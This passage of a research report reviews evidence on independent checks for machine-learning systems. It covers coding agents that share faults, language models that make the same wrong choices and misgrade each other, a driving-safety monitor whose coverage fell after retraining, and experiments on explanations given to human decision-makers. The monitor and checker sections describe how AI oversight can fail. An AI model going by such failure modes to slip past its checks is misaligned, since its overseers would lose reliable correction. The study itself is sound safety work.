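In their later experiment, Avizienis and his colleagues reported only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. This doesn't show that joint failures were rare, because many joint failures in the 1986 experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Avizienis's team also published no failure rates for the later experiment.

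In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote of three programs made failures nearly 20 times less frequent than with a single program. With the same failure counts but independent failures, three voting programs would have failed on only about one test in a million. The actual rate was more than 30 times as high, so an engineer who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's reliability.

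### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for writing and running software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and used each to produce a program. Forty-eight of the programs passed 200 screening tests and were then run on a million more.

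Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. One very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, and its expected overlap with the others accounts for about 85 of those 115. So although the excess is smaller than in 1986, it doesn't mean that the agents were more independent than the students. When Ron and colleagues looked at each language separately, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as frequent as expected.

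Most of the failures had one cause. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle containing them if the points are nearly in a line. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that ever failed, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. A group of 16 programs, a third of the whole pool, must therefore have had identical failures. Of the 121 pairs, 87 were of programs from different agent systems, and 81 were of programs in different programming languages.

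Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Sixty-eight percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the approach is useful. However, most of the improvement comes from outvoting the one very poor program. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, which is not far above 131. A vote of three protects well against a mistake that one program makes, but much less against a mistake that a third of the programs share.

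### Twelve models on 224 problems

Both of these experiments used a single task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They dropped every program that failed any of three basic tests. They counted a program, or a group of programs that votes, as reliable on a problem only if it passed all the other tests.

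Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Nogueira and colleagues estimated how much voting would have improved reliability if the programs had failed independently. The real votes achieved 43 percent of that improvement with three programs and 44 percent with five. The table shows how this share depended on what the three programs had in common.

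| | Same for all three programs | Not the same for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models made the most difference, and rewording the prompt made very little. However, no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 alone, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A developer with access to one clearly superior model should therefore test it alone before paying for a group.

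Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. Programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. On one problem about the layout of values in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on overall properties such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout.

None of the twelve models was among the largest available, and contest problems are short and precisely worded. Larger, stronger models would fail less often, and the stronger models in this study also shared fewer failures with other models.

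### Language models that check answers

A developer can also have one language model grade another's answers, but if both make the same mistake, the grader will mark a wrong answer as right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On a second set of questions, most with ten options and answered by 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice.

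Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. It is more worrying that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company. Checking one accurate model against another is therefore less likely to reveal its mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as graders. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because a grader can't credit correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself.

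They also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the agreement was error, but anyone the models misjudged had few chances of a different result.

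### Choosing a checker from another model family

Developers often pick a checker from a different family of related models, hoping it will make different errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models from five families. Each model judged whether claims were true, and the researchers read its judgement with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They measured false agreement as the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted.

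When two models came from different families rather than the same one, their average error correlation was lower with both types of probe. With one type, it fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

A second model's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its independence. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in mixed pairs, and both were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with the first probe and not at all with the second. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a developer learns far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing the models' families.

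Gorbett and colleagues also compared the first probe with the models' written answers, after adjusting the answers so they accepted claims as often as the probe did. The formula for false agreement splits the result into two parts.

| Share of false claims that both accept | Written answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by error correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
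| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first row. The probes made fewer errors than the models, but their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on claims with known answers and the models were not. Reading a model's internal activity may therefore give an auditor a more accurate checker, but not necessarily a more independent one.

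A probe also gives a confidence level, which can help find shared errors. About 10 percent of the claims that both probes accepted were false. Among the tenth of these claims with the lowest confidence, 23 percent were false, so a person who reviewed those first would find errors more than twice as fast as someone who reviewed in random order.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

A developer can't tell from the error correlations between pairs of models whether adding more models will avoid shared errors. Two invented pools of three models illustrate this. Each type of question makes up a quarter of the total.

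| Type of question | Models that are wrong in pool 1 | Models that are wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | none | A |
| Second | A and B | B |
| Third | A and C | C |
| Fourth | B and C | A, B and C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on half the questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter, exactly as independence predicts. But all three models are never wrong together in pool 1, while in pool 2 they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions. A majority vote is wrong on three quarters of the questions in pool 1 and on one quarter in pool 2, so the pairwise error rates don't determine its accuracy either.

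Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a large pool get the same question wrong. Neither voting nor software that picks a model for each question can produce a right answer in those cases. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about seven such problems.

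The format of the question also mattered. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with answer options and then without. At least one model was right on practically every question when options were given, but without them there were ten questions that every model got wrong. If dozens of models choose among a few options, one is likely to be right by luck, which makes a pool of models look more diverse than it is.

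These counts are small, so the true rate for the mathematics problems could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Chen graded the mathematics answers by software and notes that this can penalize wordy models, so a few of the shared errors may be grading errors. A question also counts as a shared error even if the models give different wrong answers. If 67 models give many different answers to an open-ended question, the user can still take the disagreement as a warning, even though none of the answers is right.

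### A better driver and a less effective monitor

It might seem possible to test a safety monitor once and keep using the result as the main system improves. The calculation would be

crash rate = the main system's crash rate without the monitor × (1 − coverage).

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether a safety monitor's coverage stays the same while a neural network learns to drive. They used the CARLA driving simulator and saved the network at five stages of training. The monitor used lidar, which the network did not, and triggered emergency braking if an obstacle was too close for the car's speed. It contained no machine learning and stayed the same throughout.

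The test had 2,400 scenarios, made by combining 150 routes with four levels of traffic and running four random variations of each combination. Every version of the network first drove each scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same drive and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them.

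This is what happened with twice the normal number of vehicles:

| | Network at the second stage | Network at the fifth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.173 | 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the later network crashed 26 percent less often than the earlier one, but with the monitor it crashed 18 percent more often. At the other three levels of traffic, it also crashed more often than the earlier network when both had the monitor, by 4 to 14 percent. Averaged over all four levels, the monitored car had 0.154 crashes per kilometre with the earlier network and 0.174 with the later one. An engineer who reused the monitor's coverage from the earlier network would have predicted 0.107 for the later one, which is 39 percent too low.

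A monitor's coverage can fall without any loss of safety. For example, if a network causes 100 dangerous situations and the monitor can resolve 80 of them, coverage is 80 percent and there are 20 crashes. If further training then removes 40 of the situations that the monitor can resolve, coverage falls to 67 percent, but there are still 20 crashes. For crashes to increase, the network must also get into more situations that the monitor can't resolve. The later network in the simulation probably did this, although Terrosi and colleagues don't identify those situations.

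Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that this can happen and do not say how common it is. Even the best version of the network crashed about once every two to three kilometres, which no real manufacturer would accept. They studied one series of training stages, and other training might have produced a different trend. They also left out accidents that a monitor can cause, such as rear-end collisions after sudden braking.

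The monitor more than halved the crash rate of every version, so the result is no reason to remove it. But its coverage varied despite its separate sensor and software, because coverage also depends on which dangers the network creates. Engineers therefore need to retest the network and monitor together whenever they retrain the network.

### What kinds of difference help

Rules can add something that a second network doesn't. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineering system in which neural networks propose actions and a layer of rules checks each important action against hard limits before it runs. The system's tasks include simulating airflow around an aircraft. In an *ablation*, which removes a component to measure its contribution, the rule layer accounted for 13 percentage points of boundary-layer capture. The boundary layer is the thin layer of air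 next to the aircraft's surface, and a simulation that captures it poorly can give misleading results.

This is evidence that the rules corrected or prevented mistakes by the networks. It comes from employees of MSBAI, which develops GURU. It concerns the quality of simulations, so it doesn't give an error correlation between the rules and the networks. The result is plausible because people can take a physical limit from engineering knowledge instead of the networks' training data, though the rules can still miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

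Of the differences between checkers that researchers have measured directly, superficial ones did little to prevent shared mistakes. Programmers 3,000 miles apart made the same geometrical mistakes, coding agents repeated a mistake in three programming languages, and new prompts barely changed which tests a model's programs failed. Using a different model helped more. In Chen's tests, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. A vote of three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote of three answers from the best model. But when Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, a vote of three was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard set of questions, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

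It would be more useful to know how much a check gains from having its own data or sensor, but none of these experiments varied either while keeping everything else the same. The argument for separate data or sensors therefore rests mostly on theory. Littlewood and Miller showed that two methods fail together less often if they have difficulty with different cases, as a camera and a lidar do, for example. By contrast, all 27 students and all 48 coding agents worked from the same document and had to solve the same geometry problems.

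By the same reasoning, a bank could probably check its lending network better with a simple rule applied to bank statements, which the network doesn't use, than with a second network trained on the same loan records.

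## Experiments with people who receive explanations or second opinions

When a hospital or bank uses a model, a person often makes the final decision. An explanation improves these decisions only if it leads the person to accept more of the model's right answers or reject more of its wrong ones. Even a faithful explanation may not do this, so researchers test explanations by giving them to people and counting the errors those people make.

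### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers usually choose cases whose correct answers they know. Some participants work alone, some see only the model's answer, and some also see an explanation. The explanation's effect is the difference in results between people who see it and people who see only the answer. A comparison with people who work alone would also include the effect of the answer itself.

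*Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are right. *Overreliance* is the share of the model's wrong answers that people accept, and *underreliance* is the share of its right answers that they reject. Performance is *complementary* if people with the model do better than either the people or the model alone.

Team accuracy can be misleading without the other two measures. Suppose a loan officer accepts 80 percent of a model's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Explanations make her more trusting, and the figures rise to 90 and 60 percent. Here are her results for 100 yes-or-no decisions:

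| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance | 20% | 10% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 60% |
| Right decisions, if the model is right on 80 | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| Right decisions, if the model is right on 50 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 45 + 20 = 65 |

With the better model, explanations seem to help, but she would also get 80 right by accepting every answer. With the weaker model, the same change in her behaviour makes her decisions worse.

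Many early experiments used models that were much more accurate than the participants, so people could improve their accuracy just by trusting the model more. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists several. In one, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with a model's predictions and explanations, but the model alone was right 87 percent of the time.

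*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to the usual definition of overreliance because it depends on luck. If a loan officer follows the same advice from a model on two identical applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, this definition counts her as right in one case and wrong in the other. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she had reason to expect the model to do better than she would. This is a fairer way to judge an individual, but the usual measure still works for comparing large groups, because random assignment spreads the luck evenly.

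### Explanations that increase agreement

Bansal and colleagues used models that were about as accurate as the participants, so that trusting the model more would not be enough to improve accuracy. About 100 people in each condition judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were words highlighted using LIME for the reviews and short arguments prepared by one of the researchers for the logic questions.

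On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they reached 89 percent, better than either people or the model alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they reached 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the model less.

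One version of the experiment used better explanations. A researcher picked the most convincing phrases by hand, and the software also highlighted phrases for the opposite answer when the model was unsure. For the beer reviews, 70 percent of the people who saw this version found the model's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. But the people who saw the better explanations were not significantly more accurate, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor test of it.

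The average across many experiments is similar. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. People helped by a model with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Compared with the model's answer alone, explanations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would add about one point.

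Even this may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, explanations added 0.05, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while in those with a high risk they added 0.28. The estimates by type of explanation were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

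Explanations with a small average effect could still be useful if they prevented the worst errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations do this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes.

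Each clinician first judged two patients without help, then six with estimates from a model. For three of the six, the estimates came from a standard model, and for the other three, from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model. The clinicians' accuracy without help was 73.0 percent, and the table shows how it changed with help.

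| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Model's estimate only | Estimate and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased models by 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They might have prevented more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse, but they clearly didn't prevent all of it.

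The heat maps did show the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted bones, whose density indicates a patient's age, and left out the lungs. A clinician who understood the map could have concluded that the model was unreliable, but the map would not have helped her diagnose the patient.

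Heat maps also added little in a smaller study of brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on medical images, describes how 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

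### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also fail to match the answer it is meant to explain. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Imperfections of XAI* with 136 people, most of whom they recruited for some knowledge of birds. Each participant named the species in 12 photographs, then saw a model's answer and an explanation, and could change their own answer. For some participants the explanation was three example photographs, and for others it was a sentence about the bird's features.

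Spitzer and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on six of the 12. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones came with a matching explanation, such as three pictures of the species it had named. The other explanations didn't match. For example, the model correctly named a Nashville warbler, but the pictures showed three other species.

A matching explanation was harmful when the model's answer was wrong. Some experts first named the right species and then saw a wrong answer from the model. They kept their own answer 57 percent of the time when the example pictures didn't match the model's answer, but only 29 percent of the time when the pictures matched. The mismatch worked as a warning, although it was just as common when the model was right.

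Non-experts who saw example pictures had a final accuracy of 49 percent when the explanations matched and 37 percent when they didn't. Experts reached about 55 to 57 percent overall, better than both their own first answers and the model's 50 percent. Every participant saw an explanation, so it isn't clear whether the experts would have done just as well with the model's answers alone.

### Why a maze differs from a diagnosis

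Fok and Weld, who also worked on the experiments with Bansal, have a theory that accounts for many of these results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They consider the explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision.

The main example is a maze. Finding a way out can take a long search, but if software draws a path, a person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the path is much easier than finding it, just as checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one.

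A heat map on an X-ray doesn't make a diagnosis easier in this way. It can direct a doctor's attention to a cloudy patch in the left lung, but she still has to decide whether the patch is pneumonia. The model may be wrong even if it used the right part of the image. If it used the wrong part, its answer may still be right, and she has to start over.

The same explanation format can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may call it terrible in the next paragraph. No explanation can verify a prediction that a borrower will repay, because repayment depends partly on future events.

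In the first study in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022), 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. They saw an answer that was right 80 percent of the time, and half of them also saw a drawn path. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues' explanation is that people check an answer if checking takes much less effort than solving the problem themselves. In a small maze, following the path saves little effort.

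Another 170 people got the path as a written list, such as "left, up, right, up". The list contained the same information as the drawing, but people who got the list accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no path. Making verification possible is therefore not enough if the explanation is tedious to use. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

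In a follow-up with 15 participants, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong answer. Each participant saw only three wrong answers, so the true rate of acceptance could still be a few percent. A more basic problem with this display is that software that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the answer without asking anyone.

No AI solved these mazes. The researchers decided which answers would be wrong and drew the paths to fit, so the paths couldn't show how a model reached its answers. The paths helped because they were evidence about the maze, and in that respect they were closer to an independent check than to an explanation of a model.

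### Testing the theory on other studies

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. In the table, "complementary" means that people with an explained model did better than people alone and better than the model alone.

| | Complementary | Complementary, but also without explanations | Not complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
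| Explanation does not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The perfect fit is a reason for some caution, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and the classification isn't always obvious. The maze study counts as a success for verification, although drawn paths made no clear difference in the smaller mazes. In two of the other successful studies, by teams led by Lee and Bowman, people could ask a language model about multiple-choice questions. A user can ask the model for details and compare them with what she knows, but she can also be talked into a wrong answer.

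A third study of multiple-choice questions, by Parrish and colleagues, gave people written arguments about long documents but didn't let them ask follow-up questions. The arguments did not produce complementary performance. This suggests that conversation may help, but the studies differed in other ways too. They also date from 2023 or earlier, and their results may not carry over to today's language models, which are far more accurate and probably more persuasive.

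Some medical studies seem to contradict the theory. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine with 106 radiologists. The non-radiologists benefited from explained advice when it was correct. The advice may simply have persuaded them. But the explanation may also have allowed a kind of verification, because a doctor who would overlook a small fracture might recognize it once someone points to it. The radiologists were already accurate on most cases and had less to gain.

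All the advice in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* was correct, so this study also can't show whether explanations helped people check the advice or only persuaded them to accept it. Explanations that made people accept any advice would have produced a perfect result.

Fok and Weld acknowledge that verification is a matter of degree, which makes the theory more convincing. It then predicts that explanations will help most when a person can check an answer quickly but would take a long time to find it. For a stronger test, researchers would classify tasks by how long their answers take to check and to find before running the experiments.

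### Learning when to trust a model

People might also learn from experience which explanations to distrust, but most experiments give them little chance to. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with a model had done worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The typical study had one session with about 30 cases, and participants were never told the correct answers. Only ten of the 74 included groups that were told.

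Berger and colleagues measured how far people with a model did better or worse than the better of the two alone:

| People who saw explanations | Difference, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Feedback may therefore make explanations helpful rather than harmful, but none of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, and the studies with feedback could have differed from the rest in many other ways. In Bansal's experiments, participants learned the correct answer after every case, and those who saw explanations did better than the model or people alone. But so did those who saw only the model's confidence, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanations.

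Feedback is also hardest to get for some of the most important decisions. A loan officer doesn't learn whether the applicants she refuses would have repaid, so she could follow a model's bad advice for years without finding out.

### Second opinions and evidence for both sides

A person can use a model's answer as a second opinion if she forms her own view first. Bansal and colleagues examined 409 participants' accounts of how they had used the model, and a quarter described using it this way. This was more common on the logic questions, where the model's answer appeared in a separate panel, than on the reviews. Fok and Weld warn that explanations shown too early can anchor people to the model's answer.

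An organization can also combine the two judgements by a formula. If a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 80 percent and a model puts it at 30 percent, their average is 55 percent. Berger and colleagues consider it well documented that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements gives better results than either alone. That contrasts with the average loss when people see a model's output and decide for themselves. A likely reason is that a doctor who hasn't seen the model's answer can't be swayed by it, although the two findings come from different experiments.

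Another option is to divide the cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested this on chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The model was more accurate on easy X-rays and physicians were more accurate on hard ones. When the model read every X-ray first and passed the ones it was unsure about to physicians, the results were better than either achieved alone. An invented example with 100 X-rays shows why:

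| Correct readings | 70 that the model is sure about | 30 that it is unsure about | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Physicians alone | 56 | 21 | 77 |
| Model first, physicians for unsure cases | 63 | 21 | 84 |

This approach works without giving physicians an explanation, but the model has to identify its hard cases. Nobody checks the seven X-rays that it misreads with high confidence. A true second opinion, in which the physician and the model both read every X-ray, could catch some of those errors but would take more work.

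Software can also present the evidence for and against several answers instead of justifying only one. Bansal and colleagues tested a simple version, which highlighted words for both a positive and a negative reading of a review, or gave arguments for the two most likely answers to a logic question. In a pilot study with beer reviews, this reduced the harm when the model was wrong, but also the benefit when it was right. In the main experiments, overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw reasons for only one answer.

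The study also tested showing both sides only when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. People can doubt an answer without knowing the right one, and some of the model's mistakes came with high confidence.

Evidence for each option may work better when people can check it. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, but paths to all three would let a person compare their lengths. Fok and Weld predict, but don't show, that only the display with all three paths would produce complementary performance.

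None of these experiments randomly assigned people to get either an explanation or an independent second opinion on the same cases, so they can't show which of the two prevents more errors. Trials that use AI as a second reader in breast screening come closer to testing second opinions in practice. A direct comparison would also have to report how often the second opinion shared the model's mistakes.

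## What deployed systems use and what the law requires

### A second reader in breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening in which a commercial AI system took over part of the radiologists' work. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

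The system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The highlights showed radiologists where to look but didn't explain why the system had marked those areas.

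| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who get a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI support would not raise their rate by more than 20 percent. It didn't show that AI lowers the rate. The best single estimate is the 12 percent reduction in AusDoc's headline, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

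The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while the number of interval cancers differed by only about 11. The extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78 percent even if both groups had the same number of interval cancers. Some of those extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for cancers still confined to where they began, so harmless findings are less likely to explain the whole gain.

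Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. A hospital could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence without knowing how it scores a mammogram, and London's argument from reliability supports doing so. The trial also avoided the main weakness of the pneumonia tests by measuring what happened to women when the scores affected their care.

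The MASAI trial is weaker evidence about independent second opinions, because the radiologists saw the system's marks and so didn't read the mammograms independently. The trial also can't separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of sending the riskiest mammograms to two people. A mark partly serves as an explanation, since it lets a radiologist check a spot she would otherwise have passed over. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by early 2026.

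### Monitors in aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities are used to approving systems whose safety depends on a backup. Under European and American rules for large airliners, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and engineers must show that catastrophic combinations of failures are extremely improbable, usually meaning less than one per billion flight hours. A manufacturer can meet this target with two separate systems only if it shows that one cause is unlikely to disable both. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing alone can't establish this, so engineers also have to analyse shared power supplies, sensors and software.

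EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has applied the same approach to machine learning. Its 2020 AI roadmap expected that engineers might not always be able to understand a model well enough. To reduce the remaining risk, it suggested, among other measures, monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional backup. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes such a design for aircraft, in which a monitor and a recovery function safeguard a complex function, much like the Simplex architecture on Nesti's rover. An independent check can help here when an explanation can't, because a pilot has no time to read why a command was wrong.

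Car regulators prescribe less. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves the driving software before sale. UN Regulation 157, which European authorities use to approve automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to document its safety concept and the car to pass driving tests, but doesn't require a separate monitor. Many carmakers also follow ISO 26262, an industry standard that lets them divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components. An approval of this kind should cover a particular version of the driving network, because in the CARLA simulations the same monitor caught a smaller share of crashes after further training.

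When the European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026, it left civil aviation under the existing aviation certification system. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules. The amendment moved machinery, including factory robots, to a similar arrangement, with new safety requirements due by August 2028.

### The Apple Card complaints

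Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple wrote that he, too, had received much better terms than his wife. The entrepreneur blamed a black-box algorithm, which a customer service agent couldn't explain.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the Department. The bank could name the factors in every case, such as credit score, debt and missed payments. Couples who thought they had identical finances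 often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

The Department found no unlawful discrimination. The regression was stronger evidence than the bank's explanations, since the bank had an interest in naming harmless factors. The Department checked that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy, but it doesn't describe testing whether the model had relied on the named factors. The regression didn't require anyone to understand the model, but it couldn't explain an individual applicant's limit. It also didn't show whether the limits matched what each person could repay. The Department pointed out that income and credit history can reflect past discrimination, so treating people with equal records equally can preserve the effects of that discrimination.

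The bank had explanations that the customers couldn't get, although the complaints are often described as being about an unexplainable algorithm. The Department noted that federal law requires lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit. The bank raised both women's limits within days and dropped a rule that had made new customers wait six months before appealing.

In June 2020 the two companies also began giving some refused applicants a list of steps, such as reducing card debt or paying overdue bills, and approving those who completed them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. The list is a counterfactual explanation that the companies commit to honor. Applicants don't have to guess whether the advice will still hold when their other circumstances change, which was the difficulty Günther and colleagues found with ordinary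 counterfactuals.

The bank also tried a second assessment for some people with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have refused. With their permission, it looked at their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods used, and it offered those it approved a limit of up to $2,500. It ended the programme because the data didn't improve accuracy. Separate data can improve a check only if they help predict repayment. A second assessment of refusals alone also can't catch a wrong approval.

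### Reasons for refusal under American law

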